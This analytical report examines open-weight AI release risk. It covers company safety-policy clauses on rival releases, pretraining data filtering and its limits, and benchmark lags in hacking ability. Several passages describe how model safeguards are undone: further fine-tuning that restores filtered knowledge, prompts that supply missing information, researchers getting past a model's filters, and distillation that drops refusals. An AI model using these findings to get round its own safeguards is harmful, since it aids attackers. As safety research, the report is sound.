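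One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. If a release may score no more than 10 points above the original 40, the third release fails, even though it scores only 4 points above the second. OpenAI's framework takes a similar approach for biology, defining High by how much the model helps a novice compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". A model that only matches its competitors can therefore still be High.

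An absolute threshold is stricter still, because it rules out releasing any model with a given capability, whatever else is available. Tse and colleagues propose suspending a release if the model crosses a red line, such as a specified level of biological or cyber capability. They also propose that developers check periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold. They argue that open-weight models should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones, because their developers cannot control what happens after release.

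But the same framework recommends lighter evaluation for models well below the closed frontier. As the frontier advances, that category will include models that would once have led the field. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models could eventually reach High. The red lines therefore need to apply to every release that could plausibly cross them, including models well behind the frontier when they are released.

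Neither remedy deals with a company that ignores it. A developer that stops at the third release gives up the benefits of a fourth, while a competitor can publish one anyway. Stopping may still be worthwhile because it gives defenders time to prepare, though that time will be short if other developers are close behind.

### When a rival goes first

Developers of closed models use the same reasoning in their safety policies. Under the "Marginal risk" section of the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area" if another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards.

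Under OpenAI's own conditions, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. To avoid a race to the bottom, it must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

This last condition may do little to constrain OpenAI if the rival has published its weights, because almost any protection around an OpenAI service would then be stronger. The decision would depend mostly on the judgement about overall risk, which is a marginal-risk assessment with all the problems of the invented series. The overall-risk condition is still hard to satisfy honestly, because weaker safeguards would also help people who would never switch to an open-weight model.

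The framework thus uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a moving one to decide what to do about it. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause on rivals drew criticism when OpenAI published it. The wording may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. If anything, the company's recent conduct has been more cautious. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company paused internal training and held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

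Earlier versions of Anthropic's counterpart, the Responsible Scaling Policy, already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small. Version 3.0, in force since February 24, 2026, went further. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development whenever it did not have adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

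OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic's new policy requires only that a rival be close behind. The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, which is a real danger. But if several leading developers adopted the same condition while roughly level, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to pause.

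## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training: Deep Ignorance and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A company that decides to publish a model can still try to make it know less about weapons or hacking. Refusal training does not achieve this, as OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss showed, because the knowledge stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that further training of a finished model usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over its existing capabilities, which a little more training can remove.

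Filtering dangerous material out of the training data leaves no dangerous knowledge in the model to uncover, so an attacker has to find suitable material and teach it to the model. In principle, this makes filtering the built-in safeguard most likely to keep working after a model's weights are published. OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss had little visible effect, and the large developers have given too few details of their filtering for outsiders to work out why it succeeds or fails. *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested filtering with published code and models.

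### Screening the training data

The team wanted a model with little knowledge of the biology relevant to weapons and as much knowledge as possible of everything else. The training data contained hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so the team built a two-stage filter. In the first stage, a simple program searched for terms such as "pathogen" from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, sorted the remaining documents into dangerous material and ordinary biology.

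The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. The classifier used an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computing power that went into training the model. That share should shrink as models grow, because a larger model takes more computing power to train on each document while the classifier's work stays the same. For a model with ten times as many weights and the same training text, it would be about 0.08 per cent, so the computing power needed is a weak reason not to filter.

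The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the most heavily filtered model, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword list had flagged, about 8 per cent of the main training text and 9 per cent of the text for a shorter final phase. Another model had the same main training, but in the final phase the team kept flagged documents that the classifier rated harmless. The filtering removed a good deal of ordinary science from both models' training data, because the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

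### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Many of its questions can be answered without knowing those facts. Always picking the longest option would score 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four options. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. It also prepared a harder version that never presents the options side by side.

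The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They also did somewhat worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

However, the tests of general knowledge left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap with what the filter was meant to remove. The team did check school and college biology, but a vaccine researcher might still find a filtered model noticeably worse in ways these tests would not show.

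### How much retraining the effect survived

The team then tried to undo the filtering by training the models further on text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens of this text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand.

One of those defences, circuit breaking, disrupts how a model processes dangerous subjects internally. It wore off quickly even with further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, so a business adapting such a model to its own documents could disable the safeguard by accident. The same training did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

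Still, 300 million tokens are only about 0.06 per cent of the text the models originally learned from, and training on that many took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much, and anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand. They expect suitable training material to be scarcer than computing power, since the research collection they used cost its makers more than $200,000, including the accompanying tests. Genuinely dangerous material might take rarer expertise to assemble. But they also say that the link between the effort of collecting such material and how well it works is poorly understood, so the size of this obstacle is uncertain.

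Filtering failed when the team gave the models the missing information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking helped against this attack, and a model with both filtering and circuit breaking did best against most of the attacks, but none of the models withstood retraining and supplied text together.

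O'Brien and colleagues point out that when a search engine can find the missing text, a person could read it without a model, so the model's help is limited. That argument is fair for a single fact, but weaker when the model can explain a difficult paper to a novice or reconcile it with other papers. Filtering removes what a model remembers but not its ability to reason about what it reads, and that ability improves with each generation of models.

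### Which harms filtering can affect

Filtering seems to work only for some kinds of harm. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to talk into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better when the missing knowledge is precise. Facts about a particular virus come from a small set of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, likewise consider filtering more promising against complex harms such as weapon development than against simple ones such as offensive text. Filtering would have done little about WormGPT, because a model that can write normal business emails can also write fraudulent ones.

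The models in the experiment were also small by current standards, handled only text and had not been trained as chatbots. In later work described in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford trained language models with up to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger ones. This is encouraging, but the largest open-weight models have more than a thousand times as many weights, so the trend may not hold for them.

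In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtering harder to undo, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. While their model learned from filtered text, they repeatedly adjusted it to make it worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-weight model then needed over 20 times as much further training on medical papers as a model with filtering alone. They also agree with *Deep Ignorance* that filtering resists retraining better than attempts to make a finished model forget. But the model with filtering alone still caught up after enough training on medical text.

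Other researchers doubt that developers know what to filter. Tse and colleagues note that research has not established which training content produces which capability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses, but that it is still the safer option because defences added after training are so weak. The paper suggests that developers of closed models could offer the public a filtered version and keep a fully capable one for trusted users. The developer of an open-weight model could publish only the filtered version.

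The UK AI Security Institute ranks the choice of training data and audits with full access to the weights as its two most important techniques for open-weight models. The institute helped run *Deep Ignorance*, so its endorsement isn't independent. Stephen Casper, who co-led that study, also led the review that treats filtering as promising, and he helped write the 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues. These three favourable assessments therefore depend heavily on one experiment and the people who ran it.

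### Moonshot's attempt

In late October 2026, a week after China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools, Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately limited the model's hacking ability. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the text for mid-training, a phase between the first broad training and the final adjustments. Moonshot also removed it from the tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewarded for success, but kept the general programming work.

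It then compared the model with a similar version trained without these measures. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unrestricted version scored 90.5 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 81.0. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score was about a tenth lower and its failure rate twice as high, at 19 per cent of the tasks rather than 9.5, but it could still do most of them. The Indian Express reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro also outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, and that nobody had independently verified the results.

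Moonshot AI's method differs from that of *Deep Ignorance* in a way that probably affects how long the protection lasts. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top. Moonshot has not claimed that it filtered Kimi K3's original training text, so whatever Kimi K3 knew about hacking was there from the start. Moonshot left out the further reading and practice that would have added to that skill. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their models' training text from the first document onwards, so their results on retraining may not apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

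Moonshot has also reported no test of the model after hostile retraining, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. If a modest amount of training on hacking tasks brought Kimi K3.1 Pro back to 90 per cent, the filtering would have achieved little.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on November 4, the promised date, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* confirms. The licence lets people modify the model and pass it on. Few can modify it at home, because its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy rounding, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. For now, the model's size may do more than the filtering to keep unskilled attackers from retraining it.

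Agent Arena, which ranks models' general usefulness based on more than 17,500 real working sessions, placed the model first among open-weight models and 13th overall. No outside test of its hacking ability appears to be public yet. An obvious one would be to repeat the test that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute ran on Kimi K3, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

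### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

A model can write excellent software without knowing how a virus spreads between mammals, but not without understanding how programs fail. Defenders who look for flaws to repair and attackers who look for flaws to exploit do the same work up to the last stage, and both learn it largely from ordinary code. Bengio and colleagues use programming as their example of a capability that attackers can use but that is too commercially valuable for developers to give up.

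Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this explanation. It scored higher on hacking than Kimi K3, even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from the new training. Moonshot also trained it much harder on programming, and reports that it scored 65.7 per cent on a test of practical computer work, Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to the scores of the best closed models. General skill probably accounts for much of the rise in the hacking score, though some relevant material may also have got through the filter.

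An attacker would also find it easier to restore hacking knowledge than biological knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues rely on good biological training material being scarce and expensive, but material on computer security is plentiful because thousands of people study it for a living. A computer can also check at once whether an attempted hack succeeded, while a biological result may take weeks in a laboratory. Finally, filtering failed in *Deep Ignorance* when the user supplied the information, which is what hackers normally do when they give the model the program they want to attack.

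Tencent, the owner of WeChat, limited the cybersecurity training of its Hy4 model, released on November 4, to defensive work such as finding software flaws and helping to fix them. According to Sunil and Baptista, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, Tencent left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses. Attack and defence are hard to separate this way, because finding flaws is the first half of an attack, and many honest security teams test their own systems for weaknesses.

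Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software, and judged that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Unlike Moonshot, Tencent gave no score for an unfiltered version, so it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the filtering. At the launch, Tencent planned to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba was more cautious and unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

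### Models that nobody filtered

Even perfect filtering changes only the model a developer is about to release. Let *m* be the most that any published model can already do for an attacker, and *s* what the new model can do. After the release the attacker has

max(m, s)

which is never less than *m*. Filtering lowers *s*. It can keep the new model from raising the maximum, but it can't bring the maximum down.

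Moonshot's figures illustrate this roughly. On the same internal test, an October version of DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1 Flash scored 85.7. Publishing the unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have raised the best score available to attackers to 90.5. Publishing the filtered version left it at 85.7, because anyone who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro too weak can use DeepSeek's model. The filtering therefore lowered Kimi's score by 9.5 points, but the best score available to attackers was only 4.8 points lower than it would otherwise have been, about half as much.

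This agrees with Moonshot's stated aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But the results that IT之家 published include no DeepSeek score for two other hacking tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the closed models on both but beats the only other open-weight model listed, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, by 74.7 to 54.4 on ExploitBench and 20.7 to 15.0 on ExploitGym. An attacker who wants to avoid the closed models' safeguards cares mostly about the open-weight scores, and the release may have raised the highest open-weight scores on these two tests despite the filtering.

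The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers can make a harmful model disappear sooner by offering a safer replacement. That should work for people who use the newest model. But attackers have no reason to upgrade to a model that is worse at what they want, and they can keep using their copies of Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's model. If another company publishes an unfiltered model in January that scores 90.5, Moonshot's filtering will have delayed them by about two months.

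## GLM-5.2 and the measured lag behind closed models

On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Four days later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 for anyone in any country to download. Nothing suggests that one event caused the other, but an attacker hoping to misuse Fable 5 now had an obvious alternative. How much capability he lost by switching depended on how far GLM-5.2 lagged behind Fable 5.

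### The order and the release

The government did not publish the order, so most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence.

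Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strict filters and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's filters. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

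Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order did not block access to anything the Amazon researchers had found, because the order did not cover Kimi K2.7.

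The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on June 13 and published the weights on June 16, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Press reports often use the first date, and CAISI uses the second. The second matters here because Z.ai could still have monitored and banned users before the weights were public.

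The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that Washington was worrying about the wrong model. Attackers who used American services through fake accounts left the provider a record of their targets and methods. With GLM-5.2 and eight Nvidia H200 chips, they could work unobserved. In the formula u = c − k, the cost *k* includes the risk of getting caught, so a private model can be worth more to an attacker than a better one that is monitored. Saxe's argument requires GLM-5.2 to be good enough for serious attacks, but not to equal Mythos 5. Several groups have tried to measure whether it is good enough.

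### Counting the months

To measure a lag, a tester looks for the first closed model that did as well as the open-weight one. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the calculation as

gap = D − T

where *D* is the open-weight model's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months. But by June Fable 5 already scored 60, and the calculation cannot show when an open-weight model will get there.

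Small differences in score can change the measured lag by months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. On that index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, five months older, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5, more than eight months older, scored 150.0. Matching Kimi K2.6 with GPT-5 gives a lag over three months longer than matching it with Gemini 3 Pro, and the margins of error are wide enough to allow either match.

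Testers also need a way to compare models that took different tests. CAISI borrows one from school examinations, called item response theory. It gives each model *i* a capability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On its charts, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model succeeds at a task half the time, a model 400 points better succeeds about 91 per cent of the time. The method assumes that one number describes a model's ability, which is convenient but doubtful for a model that is good at finding flaws and bad at exploiting them.

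### Short tasks and a simulated network

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first public measurement of the lag in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest needed a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

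GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a single long attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model must steal data from a protected internal database, which requires it to explore the network, steal passwords and move between machines, among other things. The steps are grouped into nine milestones so testers can see where a model gets stuck.

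The open-weight models were further behind on this test. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models at hacking even then. V4-Pro therefore lagged by at least seven months on the network.

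UK AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The earlier figures come from internal tests, so outsiders cannot check how comparable they are to the new ones, which are based on two models. The institute puts less weight on the network result because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

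Open-weight models were also much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts are little help on this network, where V4-Pro always gets stuck early, but the lower price matters for easier tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

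### Writing exploits

CAISI also placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. It matched the model's general ability with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

Part of CAISI's evidence came from ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit in stages, from reaching the flawed code and crashing the program, through reading and changing the program's memory, to running any code on the target. That last stage, called arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker take over the target. *ExploitBench* (2026) reports that the grader repeats each exploit with the memory arranged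 differently, so an exploit that depends on a lucky arrangement fails.

CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent of the available credit, Opus 4.8 at 38.1, GPT-5.5 at 40.7 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April, at 57.2. GLM-5.2 was therefore a poor replacement for a Mythos model at this kind of work. If somebody had completely broken Fable 5's safeguards, the June order could have kept a real advantage from foreign attackers, though Anthropic denies that anyone had broken them completely.

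CAISI switched off the closed models' service safeguards for these scores. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it overstates what the public can get from the deployed version. GLM-5.2's safeguards were much patchier. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of 10 exploit-development tasks. Those tasks involved much the same skills without a stated intent to harm, and an attacker has no reason to state one. UK AISI also reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the open-weight models.

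UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2. They gave it 32 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. The GLM-5.2 score was slightly higher than the one CAISI had given it two weeks before. Kimi K3 earned its score entirely in the earlier stages and did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether the model could help an attacker take over a machine.

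On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, six steps further than GLM-5.2, and in one of its ten runs it completed the whole attack. The two most reliable closed models had finished six and seven times out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 to about 45 per cent. If the rate really is 10 per cent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, because

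1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

In the simulation the failed runs cost only computing time. On a real network each of them could alert somebody.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further estimates, including an October 2026 estimate for hacking ability. By then GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was the best open-weight model at hacking on Epoch AI's index.

| Source | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
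|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| UK AISI | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| UK AISI | The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | At least 7 |
| CAISI | Hacking, several tests combined | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| yaroslavvb | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
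| Epoch AI | General ability | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, several tests combined | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Estimates for GLM-5.2 alone range from 3.4 months to almost 7, so the measured lag depends about as much on the choice of test as on the choice of model. It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk since 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

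The spread is partly because developers can prepare their models for public tests, either deliberately or by accident when the questions turn up in the training data. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. Z.ai claimed that the model's programming ability was between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a software test of its own, CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which is older than both. Private tests can overstate the gap, however, if the testers rent an open-weight model from a hosting company that runs it badly.

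The lag varies even more with the kind of work. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compares Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 with Claude models on locating people and writing software for simulated weapons. When the models estimated where people lived from a week of their Twitter posts, the median error was 20 kilometres for Mythos Preview, 26 for Kimi K3 and 31 for GLM-5.2, a difference that would hardly matter to someone trying to find a dissident. With photographs, the error was 37 kilometres for Mythos Preview and 385 for Kimi K3. When the models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle, Anthropic's Opus 5 hit the target on 20 per cent of launches and Kimi K3 on 1.6 per cent.

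Anthropic ran these tests itself, and because it sells closed models, it would benefit if people believed open-weight models were dangerous. The weapons tests were simulations in which each model worked alone, and Anthropic thinks a human partner could correct many of the weaker models' mistakes. Anthropic did not convert the results into a lag in months, which was probably wise because the results have so little in common.

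### What shortens the lag

Companies that publish a model's weights often publish their methods as well. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for GLM-5.2, for example, cites a technical report on the GLM-5 family and a paper on a faster way to process long texts. A competing open-weight developer can use a published improvement in its next model without repeating the failed experiments behind it.

A developer can also use distillation, which means sending a closed model many questions and training its own model to produce answers like the closed model's. Suppose a company's model solves a hard programming problem once in 1,000 attempts. The company pays for all 1,000 to get one solution to train the model on. Once the trained model solves such problems reliably, a competitor can buy a solution for the price of one answer. The competitor chooses which answers to train on, so its model need not learn the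 original's refusals.

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI estimates how much distillation contributed to the models they tested. Its effect probably depends on who can use the closed model. If a public service refuses to write exploits, a competitor cannot easily collect good examples of them, and competitors can collect even fewer answers from a model that only a few trusted partners can use. Service safeguards may therefore slightly lengthen the lag for the abilities they block, a benefit the substitution argument leaves out.

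Training also takes less computing power as methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it calls this figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored only two points lower on Epoch AI's index, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh as many. It also scored 22 points higher than the original GPT-4 of 2023, with about a quarter of the computing power. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* attributes GLM-5.2 to this kind of efficiency rather than massive computing power, but the city government is not a neutral source on a local company.

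### What lengthens it

The same estimates show why closed developers stay ahead. They can spend ten times as much computing power on a model, while a company with fewer chips has to wait until better methods bring the cost down. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, a company with *R* times less of it waits about

log₂(R) × h

months. With an invented *h* of four months, a tenfold disadvantage means a wait of about 13 months. Kimi K2.5 took less than half as long to come close to GPT-5. Either efficiency improves faster than in the example, or GPT-5 was an inefficient model to begin with, or Moonshot got help from published methods or other models' answers. The formula does at least show why a shortage of chips produces a delay and not a permanent barrier.

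The delay for an attacker also depends on the cost of running the model. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, which take up 1.51 terabytes, far more than a home computer can handle. It also tends to produce long answers, using 43,000 tokens per task compared with 26,000 for its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis measurements quoted by Willison. Hosting companies offer GLM-5.2 for less than a fifth of the price of Opus 4.8 per output token, but an attacker who uses one gives up the privacy that worried Saxe. An attacker who wants to work unobserved must find the chips and keep them running, or pay a criminal who does. Saxe expected a black market in such services to appear.

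### What a lag in months leaves out

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. To plan around it, defenders would need to know when real attackers will be able to do what closed models do now. Comparing test scores shows only how far GLM-5.2 lags behind closed models on those tests.

The Last Ones has no human defenders or security software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Its builders made sure there is a route to the database, and each model starts with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's one success that it can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once somebody gives it a way in. Two models that reach the same step in the simulation could perform very differently against a bank that monitors its network if one sets off more alarms.

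Average scores aren't a good measure of reliability either. An attacker who goes after thousands of small companies can use a model that usually fails, because a few successes are enough. A spy with one target and one chance needs a reliable model, and for that purpose Kimi K3 in July was further behind than its average of 17 steps suggests.

The tests may also underestimate open-weight models. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them and thinks its results are slightly too low for that reason. CAISI left their trained refusals in place. Someone who holds the weights can train the model further for hacking or give it better tools. OpenAI gained little when it tried this with gpt-oss, but gpt-oss often failed because it used its time and tools poorly. UK AISI cannot tell whether the newer models stall for similar reasons or because they do not know how to do the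 next step. If the reasons are similar, better tools might fix the problem soon after a release, without a new model.

Anthropic's drone and location tests show that a lag in hacking does not carry over to other fields, and UK AISI warns against using its own figures to draw conclusions about them. In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions than American models, but would-be attackers may lack laboratory skill rather than anything a model could supply.

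Open-weight models may take longer to match the next advance than they took to match the models of February 2026. In April, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, and the institute says the 4-to-7-month lag it measured does not predict when open-weight models will repeat them. Three months after Mythos Preview appeared, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with Mythos Preview's 57 per cent, and could not take over any target.

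## GLM-5.3: a restricted capability becomes downloadable

As of July 2026, no open-weight model had taken over a target on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview could, but Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which sometimes succeeded too. Z.ai announced the model on August 14. The company writes on the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". It held back the weights for safety work that it expected to take about two weeks, and reportedly published them on August 25, 11 days after the announcement.

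### More training on the same base model

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training, the training done after a model has learned from a large body of text. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes this training. Z.ai gave the model tasks in simulated workspaces, such as finding why a program had slowed down and proving that a repair helped. A separate AI grader checked that each task was solvable and scored the model's attempts, and the model learned from the scores. Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them.

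Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately let GLM-5.3 practise finding software flaws, so the company must have expected it to get better at hacking, though perhaps not by so much. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in source code, it scored 84.5 per cent, up from GLM-5.2's 77.2. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests what a model can do with a flaw, more than doubled, from 24.4 per cent to 54.4. This should worry Tencent, which trained its Hy4 model to find flaws but not to exploit them, on the assumption that training the first skill would not improve the second.

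GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June 16. Anyone with Z.ai's training tasks, methods and computing power could therefore have turned them into something like GLM-5.3.

However, few outsiders could have done that training. Z.ai has not disclosed the data specific to GLM-5.3, and building and checking so many tasks takes a well-funded organisation. Even OpenAI, which had all the resources it needed, achieved very little when it trained gpt-oss for hacking. Still, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that DeepSeek had recently improved its V4 Flash model in the same way, with new post-training and an unchanged architecture. A government that wants to know what attackers could do with published weights therefore has to keep testing after the release.

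### What the delay could achieve

Z.ai took more precautions than is usual for an open-weight release. In a Reuters report, Baptista and Chen describe systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. According to KrASIA, Z.ai initially limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users.

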